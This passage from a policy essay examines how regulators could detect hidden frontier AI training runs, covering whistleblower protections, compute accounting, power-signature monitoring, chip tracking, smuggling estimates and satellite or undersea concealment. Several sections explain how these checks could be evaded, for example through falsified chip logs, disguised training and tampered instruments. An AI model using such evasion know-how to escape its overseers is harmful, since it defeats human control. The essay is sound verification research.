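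Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside each company. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Unlike the groups that reviewed the Hugging Face attack afterwards, an embedded evaluator could notice a problem while a model was still in training.

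An evaluator who can talk to the developer's staff and test one model may learn a great deal about that model and nothing about another. An evaluator who can also see how the company allocates its chips has a better chance of noticing a large job that does not match anything in the safety reports, and asking why. Because the arrangement is voluntary, each company can decide how much access to give and change it later. The Commission, by contrast, decides what access its own evaluation requires.

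### Whistleblowers and searches for leakers

An overseer may learn of an undeclared model only from someone inside the company, so rules protecting employees who speak up matter as much as reporting rules. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

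A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. This definition excludes contractors and many of the employees who would know about a hidden training run, such as engineers who maintain the chips, finance staff who pay for them, and researchers with no safety role.

SB 53 narrows the gap by preserving California's general whistleblower law. An engineer whom the new act does not cover can still rely on that law to report that the company has broken SB 53, but lacks the act's protection for reporting a grave danger that breaks no law. The remaining gap matters because much internal AI work is lawful and an employee may not know which reports the company has filed.

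Illinois protects nearly the same people in nearly the same way, and also lets them report to its emergency management agency. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules, which also cover former staff and contractors, to breaches of the act.

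SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. This limit is understandable because reporters have no duty to keep a company's secrets, but insiders who spoke to the press ended the secrecy around both the President's Surveillance Program and Google's Dragonfly.

Companies also try to identify staff who leak information. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI's security team gives news articles about the company to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and staff messages. The system reportedly finds files or conversations that contain the published information and suggests who could have leaked it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

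A company has a legitimate reason to look for someone who gives its methods to a competitor. If similar details later appeared in the press, the same search could expose an employee who had lawfully warned a regulator. The state laws forbid retaliation against that employee, but they would already have lost their anonymity and may have to fight in court to keep their job. Employees who know about the searches might reasonably decide to say nothing. A regulator could reduce this risk by accepting reports through a channel that leaves no trace on company systems, and by requesting the same documents from every developer so that its requests do not reveal a source.

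### The developers' case against wider disclosure

The trade group TechNet and others opposed California's SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Some of the groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes to the bill. The usual objections to wider disclosure are that it would weaken security, expose trade secrets and cost too much.

The security objection is serious. A document explaining how a company protects an unreleased model would help anyone trying to steal the model, and sending the document to a regulator creates another copy to protect. Legislators recognised this in SB 53, finding that reports on incidents and internal use could threaten public safety if the state disclosed them. But this is mainly an argument against publication. An overseer can inspect a sensitive document at the company's offices without taking it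 away, as Illinois allows. A list of training runs, with their dates and sizes, would also help an attacker much less than a description of the company's security measures.

The same list might still be valuable to a competitor, who could infer when a new product was coming or how much the company had spent on it. Confidential reporting addresses most of this concern, provided officials keep the information secret and do not soon go to work for a rival. Deciding what the public should see is harder. The state laws let developers make their own redactions and require them to explain the reasons where they safely can. An earlier version of New York's law would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That would have protected secrets from competitors while making it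 riskier for developers to hide an embarrassing fact by calling it a secret.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The heavier state duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the three states' laws are similar enough that companies should be able to use one set of documents for much of the work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard. Each state also lets its officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, if one exists.

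Compliance could be expensive for smaller developers, and the revenue threshold spares them most of that cost. But a company with few customers and a very large computing cluster also has to tell the states almost nothing about the models it doesn't release. Legislators could close that gap at little cost by asking every frontier developer for a short confidential notice of each large training run, and requiring full frameworks and audits only from companies that can afford them.

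## Could a hidden training run be found inside a known data centre?

A developer can leave a training run out of its reports, but it still has to put the run on real chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second or 40 per cent of an H100's peak, finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds a day × 90 days) ≈ 32,150

About 32,000 H100-equivalents is only 3.2 per cent of the computing capacity of a developer with a million, but nearly a third of the capacity of a developer with 100,000.

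Suppose an overseer can enter the larger developer's data centres and read a log of what each chip has been doing. If the logs are accurate and the hidden run stays on the same 3.2 per cent of chips, checking 92 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.968^92). The reasoning is the same as for samples of nuclear material. If the developer slows the run to take 180 days, it needs half as many chips, and the overseer has to check about 185 to have the same chance. A run that moved from chip to chip would be easier to find, because it would leave entries in more logs.

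The weak point is the honesty of the logs. The developer owns the chips and normally controls the software that keeps the records. If the log of a chip used for the hidden run shows that work only some of the time, the sample of 92 becomes much less useful:

| Chance that such a chip's log shows the hidden run | Chance that a sample of 92 finds it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 10% | 26% |
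| 0% | 0% |

In the last row, checking all million chips would not help either. Iraq's unreported uranium was missing from the inspectors' list, but these chips are listed and are in a building the overseer can visit. The overseer needs evidence of what the chips were doing that the developer could not have written.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips should supply evidence of the training they run. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was training, in a form its owner could not alter. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained the fingerprints. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training to test those records.

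This plan depends on the security of the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues warn that security features in existing chips have a mixed record at best. Better chips would take years to design and install, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. One alternative the paper describes is to measure the existing chips from outside, without modifying them.

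### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a known data centre add up to all the computation it performed. It has four steps:

1. **Declare the work.** The developer lists every large job, with its code, its data, the finished model and copies of the model saved along the way.
2. **Record chip activity independently.** Instruments that the developer cannot alter measure how much power the chips draw, or copy some of the data passing between servers. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the instruments can keep only a sample.
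3. **Rerun samples.** The overseer picks stretches of declared training at random, starts from one saved copy of the model and repeats the computation on chips it trusts. The result should closely match the next saved copy. For a model that answers users' questions, the overseer reruns a random selection of questions.
4. **Reconcile the totals.** The overseer works out how much chip time the declared jobs needed and compares it with the chip time the instruments recorded.

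One way to do the last step uses this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The opening calculation used an assumed value of 40 per cent.

A million chips running for 90 days supply 2.16 billion chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation they perform about 3.11 × 10^27 FLOP. Suppose one developer declares all of it, and another declares everything except a run of 10^26 FLOP. The overseer does not know the true utilisation and has to estimate it:

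| Utilisation the overseer assumes | Chip time unexplained, honest developer | Chip time unexplained, developer hiding the run |
|---|---|---|
| 38.7% | None | None |
| 40% (correct) | None | 3.2% |
| 42% | 4.8% | 7.8% |

Estimating utilisation 1.3 percentage points too low conceals the hidden run, while estimating it two points too high makes the honest developer look worse than a cheat would look under the correct figure. Errors of this size are easy to make. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the engineering. They suggest assuming a high but achievable figure and helping developers to reach it.

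For the developer with 100,000 chips, the same run would leave 32 per cent of the chip time unexplained, and the overseer would miss it only by assuming a utilisation of 27 per cent. Reconciling totals therefore works well for small developers but poorly for the largest, unless the overseer can measure utilisation very precisely.

A developer might also try to account for the missing time by declaring work it never did. It would have to invent 3.2 per cent of its declared chip time to cover the hidden run. If the overseer reran 92 equal stretches chosen at random, it would again have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false one. If each stretch took 1,000 chip-hours, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could rerun all 92 in only about four days.

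Checking a training record by rerunning the training only works if the rerun reliably exposes a false record. Honest reruns do not always match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, so the overseer has to allow small differences but not large ones. The overseer must also guard against records designed to pass the test. One defence is to use a verifiable random draw to set the model's starting values and the order of its training data. Another is to check that each saved copy of the model shows signs of having memorised the data it was just trained on, as a genuine copy should. Researchers have tested such defences only in limited experiments, and some newer kinds of training generate their data as they go, so the order cannot be fixed in advance.

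A mathematical proof that the computation took place would avoid these problems. Cryptographers can already construct such proofs, but *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training by replaying it, describes them as still too computationally demanding and difficult for routine use in training large models.

### What electricity use can reveal

Comparing the pattern of power use with the declared work could help reveal a hidden training run when totals are too imprecise. In most large training runs, thousands of chips process a batch of data, exchange results and move on to the next batch together. This gives power use a rhythm that answering users' questions does not normally produce.

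Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, and tested it on simulated data-centre power. When the operator had declared that it was only running finished models but did not try to hide its training, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed only one meter for the site, taking at least two readings a second.

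They also tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one substantially reduced detection, hiding the run in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale training, this disguise also increased the computation needed to make an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. If the same increase applied to large models, the developer would need roughly 62,000 to 118,000 chips, instead of 32,000, to finish in 90 days.

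A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported measurements from real hardware. Kimpson used a sensor looped around the power cable to record the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that includes the H100, for 23.4 hours. He then fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity, when the chip was idle or running a finished AI model. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods in which the chip was training, including training disguised in five different ways.

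Kimpson points out a serious weakness in the method. If the recording of permitted work contains training, the monitor can later miss hidden training. An overseer would therefore have to supervise that recording or make its own on trusted chips.

Neither experiment matches the case of the million-chip developer, which trains several models openly, so its electricity use would show training every day. The overseer would have to predict the pattern each declared job should produce and look for activity that did not fit. Baker and colleagues propose this, but say more research is needed on whether a developer could imitate an expected pattern. Power readings are more convincing today for a data centre whose owner says it does no training.

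### How a check can protect secrets

A developer has good reason to refuse an inspector who wants to read its code and copy its models. Nuclear-armed states faced a similar problem when they considered letting foreign inspectors confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead. The radiation from a warhead can identify it, but a detailed measurement can also reveal its design.

Their engineers developed devices that they also called information barriers. A radiation detector and a simple computer sit inside a shielded box. The computer checks the measurement against agreed criteria, such as whether the container holds more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light.

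The warhead's owner must be sure that the box does not store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector must be sure that its green light depends on what is in the container. It helps if the two sides design the box together from simple parts and build several copies, so that the inspector can choose one at random to use and another to take apart.

Several projects tried this with hardware:

- **The Trilateral Initiative:** From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed ways for IAEA inspectors to check material from dismantled weapons without learning its design. The governments never put the system into use.
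- **The Los Alamos demonstration:** In August 2000 American scientists showed a Russian delegation a device that tested a real plutonium weapon component in a closed container.
- **The UK–Norway Initiative:** From 2007 Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, designed a device together and practised inspections. In one exercise a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

Physicists at Princeton and their colleagues later tested a method that avoids recording the secret at all. They shine neutrons through an object onto a set of detectors. The owner secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine object brings every detector to the same total. If 300 neutrons should reach one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner starts that detector at 700. A genuine object then produces about 1,000 at every detector, which reveals nothing about its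 shape, while a different object produces an uneven pattern. The owner prepares two sets of detectors. The inspector decides which set to use on a warhead already known to be genuine and which to use on the object in question, so an owner who prepared one set dishonestly would risk exposure. In 2016 the team reported that the method could tell apart arrangements of metal cubes.

These projects showed that two governments can design a measurement that does not reveal secret information. None of the devices became a routine part of arms control, so the projects are not evidence that governments will adopt such a measurement.

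The proposed counterpart for AI is a neutral data centre that both sides trust. In *AI Verification* (2026), Ben Harack of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how it could work. For each piece of work, equipment at the developer's site calculates a short code from the data, called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work back from the code to the data, but changing the data would change the code. The overseer keeps the codes and the developer keeps the data. Later, the overseer chooses some codes, and the developer brings the matching data to the neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

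Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each side would guard against the other. The overseer supplies the computers and protects them from tampering, while the developer controls what leaves the building. The developer's guards check people as they leave, and shielding blocks radio signals. The overseer may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

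*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A developer would then have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. This has an advantage over a chip's own log because the developer commits to the record before it knows which periods the overseer will examine.

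A yes-or-no answer reveals very little. A thousand such answers contain at most 125 bytes of information, while a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so nobody could steal a model this way. But Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that the pattern in a series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. An overseer could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, and analyse them again years later with better AI.

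The equipment for an AI inspection would also be more complicated than that for a warhead inspection, and harder for both sides to trust, because it would have to run many tests that change as the technology does. A warhead inspection only has to answer one fixed question about one object.

### Is this possible within a few years?

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Their plan needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and a mutually trusted data centre to analyse the evidence. In their summary table, states cannot verify such rules today, and the answer becomes "yes" only after five years of serious effort.

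They also assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in AI methods and developers training models across several small sites. A plan that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones. But it is still a plan, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

The most encouraging practical test of secrecy is a demonstration that OpenMined, a non-profit, ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration used confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data hidden while a program works on it. Harack thinks regulators could use this approach at scale now for commercial models, but doubts that today's version would withstand a determined attack by a country such as the United States or China.

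That demonstration showed that organisations can test data without handing it over, but not that they could find a training run nobody had declared. The power studies looked for undeclared training, but one used simulated data and the other a single type of measurement on a small scale. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

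#### False alarms

When hidden training runs are very rare, most alarms can be false even if the test seldom makes mistakes. Suppose an overseer examines 10,000 jobs, one of which is a hidden run, using a test that catches 87 per cent of hidden runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate jobs. The overseer should expect about ten false alarms and has an 87 per cent chance of catching the hidden run, so any given alarm is about 92 per cent likely to be false.

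The test is still useful, because investigating eleven jobs is much easier than investigating 10,000. But an overseer should not punish a developer because of an alarm alone. It could ask for an explanation, then rerun the job or inspect the chips, and only later demand a pause. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a possible design, argues that both sides need to agree on such a procedure in advance. Otherwise a developer that is cheating could blame any anomaly on a malfunction, and an overseer could mistake real malfunctions for cheating.

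#### Cost

The draft's target is a monitoring cost below 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. For a million H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $3 billion and $300 million, or $3,000 and $300 a chip. A site-wide power meter would cost far less than either limit. Precise accounting might need a sensor on every chip. One sensor for each server or rack would be cheaper but less accurate, which matters when the hidden run is only 3 per cent of the total.

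The monitoring equipment may cost less than the engineering around it. Some designs need access to proprietary connections inside servers, and developers would have to store far more records of their work. A single national regulator could reasonably start with site-wide meters, declared job lists and a few reruns.

#### Tampering

The overseer's instruments would sit in the developer's building, where the developer could tamper with them. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections can make tampering risky, and readings from different kinds of instrument can be checked against each other. The working draft relies on the developer having to deceive every layer every time to stay hidden, since a single detection would expose it. Tampering would also take skilled people, any of whom might report it.

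That argument is strongest against a company, whose government can search its offices and prosecute its managers. A state that controls the company, the guards and the local chip suppliers can test an attack in private on copies of the equipment before trying it in the data centre. The Oxford forecast therefore seems reasonable for regulators overseeing domestic companies, if those companies have to cooperate. It looks optimistic for an agreement between the United States and China, because the equipment would have to survive attacks by the people best able to mount them.

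#### Speed and certainty

A check also has to be fast. If an overseer reconciled the totals every three months, a 90-day run could finish, and the developer could copy the model, before anyone noticed a gap. Daley describes a discovery at that stage as information rather than a warning. Power monitoring could raise an alarm within a day, so the slower steps would be most useful for confirming what had happened.

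Even with better instruments, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither figure came from a scientific calculation. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley fears a similar dispute over AI, in which opponents of an agreement treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification has failed.

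Shared experiments could narrow that dispute before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI developers and governments could start with a much smaller trial, in which one team hides training runs of different sizes in a working data centre and another tries to find them. The results would show whether an overseer can detect a run that uses 3 per cent of the chips or only a run that uses 30 per cent.

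## Could a hidden data centre be found?

Power meters and reruns cannot help an overseer who does not know a data centre exists. An undeclared AI site could be even harder to recognise than Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya, because it may be just a plain building with a lot of cooling equipment.

Most research on the subject is about a possible future agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training, under which each could check the other. No such agreement exists, so a state or company with an unannounced data centre today usually has no duty to declare it.

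### What each method observes

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for checking AI agreements and asked how small a site could become before each detection method stopped working. The main methods are:

| Method | What it observes | Who must cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Chip makers, sellers and their governments | Buyers can pass chips on |
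| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and construction | Nobody in the country under observation | Small sites look ordinary |
| Aircraft and drones | The same things in finer detail | The state that controls the airspace | That state can refuse |
| Electricity records | Large loads that hardly change between day and night | Electricity companies | Some factories and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads |
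| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic signals | Whoever controls the land nearby | They can confirm a suspicion but not search a country |
| Intelligence and human sources | Communications, purchases, hiring and what insiders know | Insiders willing to talk | Small sites have few insiders |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than trying to detect secret data centres. Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An overseer with access to those companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared building.

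Tracking is much harder for chips that companies have already sold. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there. Alternatively, they could verify a chip's rough location by timing its responses to servers in known places, but most chips would first need better protection against tampering. Neither method would find chips whose owners never declared them.

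### How many chips can outsiders trace?

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them, but located the sites housing only 15 per cent.

The second figure is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. Governments could find many more by asking the chips' known owners. But knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, as a company with a million chips may keep them in dozens of buildings.

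Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips. The rest belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips could complete 31 separate runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

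The estimate may also be too low, because it counts only chips without a known owner, and chips with a known owner can go missing too. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are, and some or all of them may have an innocent explanation.

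### The evidence from chip smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's computing capacity, 3 per cent of the world's, and 20 times what the 32,000-chip run needs.

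Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's missing chips and an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro account for almost 90 per cent of that total. Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a central estimate of 530,000.

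The other method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to handle, which gave an estimate of 700,000 chips. The similar results are encouraging, but some of the same chips probably appear in both calculations, and each estimate's range spans roughly a factor of ten.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Assuming every alleged case is real, smugglers have moved about 375,000 H100-equivalents if investigators found 80 per cent of the total, or 3 million if they found only 10 per cent. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

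Other researchers also found substantial smuggling, though its scale is very uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, searched public records for individual purchases. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia.

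Fifty-six H100s would take more than 140 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so those purchases alone could not support a large hidden run. But C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade. The documents show that a country's purchasing records can reveal chips that are missing from the seller's records.

Many of the chips smuggled into China probably sit in ordinary companies' server rooms, since selling them within the country is legal and some vendors described orders of a few hundred at a time. A government planning a secret project would have to gather tens of thousands of them in places where they could work together. The smuggling figures are better evidence that sales records become unreliable after the first sale than that any large secret site exists.

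### What satellites can see

The best public test of satellite detection comes from an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures) that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

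Four sites are too few to establish a sharp limit. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. The perfect score for large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the sample size. With 20 large sites, a classifier with a true miss rate of 14 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. With 100 large sites, so would one with a true miss rate of only 3 per cent.

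A more serious problem with the sample is that its data centres had to be known already for the classifier's answers to be checked. A site that its owner had tried to hide might look quite different. The detection rate also does not measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier would wrongly flag in a nationwide search.

The need for cooling is stronger evidence for a limit near 10 MW. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but give off about 10 MW of heat, which usually requires large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of large towers stands out.

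A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units. Even for larger sites, satellite images mainly produce a list of places to check, since 3 per cent of a million smaller buildings, or 30,000, also have cooling towers.

Electricity records can shorten the list of possible sites. By one estimate, the world has only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, although that is probably an undercount. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power day and night, and American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. The records are useful only if electricity companies share them and the site gets its power from the grid.

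Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If satellites had a 60 per cent chance of revealing a site and electricity records independently had a 50 per cent chance, both would miss it 20 per cent of the time. A state trying to hide a site would probably try to defeat both methods, so the chance of missing it could be much higher.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them. They cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis, that they did little work on concealment, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

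A run of 10^26 FLOP on about 32,000 chips falls within that uncertain range. It would draw about 32 MW, three times the level above which the classifier found every data centre. An overseer with good satellite coverage would probably notice the site if it looked like a normal data centre, but might miss a concealed one. A developer that could wait nearly ten months would need only about 10,000 chips, and Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could let several smaller sites share the work.

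### Could a state divert enough chips?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that both countries can inspect. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described Microsoft's tests in India, now works at the group. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so his account is well informed but not independent.

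The group's estimate is a forecast about a search that nobody has tried. It is much higher than the 78 per cent that Epoch AI traced to an owner, but governments could demand customer records that outside researchers cannot see.

A reader commenting on a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project quotes a more detailed estimate from its supplement on covert projects. With 80 per cent confidence, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. American analysts might strongly suspect a violation long before their evidence became unambiguous.

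Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 0.1 per cent would be 22,000 and 1.4 per cent would be 308,000. A data centre with 22,000 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months, and one with 308,000 could finish it in nine or ten days. The scenario is set later, when the world has many more chips. The same reader gives the group's median estimate for a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the group replied that this figure does not yet allow for detection.

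The group therefore does not expect an agreement to prevent all secret training, but it does expect a secret project to progress slowly. Its best guess is that a secret project with a tenth of a declared project's research compute would progress six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for another tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, or 12 to 64 times using the ends of the interval.

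According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. An agreement that missed that project's chips would provide only temporary safety, so the plan aims to solve the main safety problems in that time.

#### Objections to the estimates

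Evidence from chip smuggling suggests that the 1.4 per cent upper figure may be too low. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 3 per cent of the world's compute into China despite export controls, and even the low end of its range, about 1.3 per cent, is close to that upper figure. The comparison is imperfect because the smuggling took several years, much of it was discovered, and the plan assumes stricter controls. But those controls do not exist yet, and a state preparing to cheat could start collecting chips more than a year in advance.

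The same reader also objected that a secret project might catch up by rediscovering methods that the agreement had banned. On one rough estimate, the human brain performs the equivalent of one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) a second, about the peak speed of a single H100. By that measure, a secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have the raw capacity of more than a million brains. The group replied that methods, unlike chips, can spread to a secret project. Its plan therefore lets declared projects add chips while limiting new methods.

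If that reply is right, the secret project would fall behind declared ones, but it might still build something dangerous. A million hidden chips are 5 per cent of a world total of 20 million and only 0.5 per cent of 200 million, but they can do the same amount of work in either case. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, calls the extra declared chips "dry tinder", because companies or governments could quickly put them to dangerous uses if the agreement collapsed.

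A secret project might also avoid much of the training by stealing a finished model, or by training its own model on another model's answers. The AI Futures Project lists both as problems that need more research. Its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan. Most of their uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. The estimates are useful for comparing policies, but they are too uncertain to use as a safety margin in a treaty.

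### Data centres under the sea

An underwater data centre has no cooling towers for a satellite to see. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable. The site would need 150 to 200 MW, and undersea cables already carry much more than that.

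Repairs would be the hardest part of running a hidden data centre underwater. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But those servers did not contain GPUs, and nobody could repair them until the capsule came up. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a 90-day run on 32,000 chips would have nearly 1,400 interruptions. Not all of them would need hands-on repair, but large clusters often need staff to replug or clean network connections.

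An overseer would struggle to find an underwater data centre once it was running. In most open coastal water, the warmth reaching the surface would be too slight to distinguish from natural variation. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km of the site, mostly inside the state's territorial waters. The hum of the site's transformers would also resemble that of wind farms and ships.

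Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. An overseer can use satellites to track those ships and monitor the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. Repeated repair visits would give the overseer more chances to spot the site.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state that cares more about secrecy than cost could hide a data centre underwater, but that a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be easier. Their conclusion is a reason to worry less about underwater sites, but not to think hidden sites in general are much less likely.

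### Why cheaper training shifts attention to researchers

Whether an overseer can find a hidden site depends heavily on the size of the training run it is looking for. At the speed assumed earlier, and with each chip needing about a kilowatt including cooling, a 90-day run would require:

| Size of run | Chips | Power | What a site would look like if nobody hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,150 | 32 MW | A data centre with large cooling equipment |
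| 10^25 FLOP | 3,215 | 3.2 MW | A commercial building with ordinary chillers |
| 10^24 FLOP | 322 | 0.3 MW | A few shipping containers |

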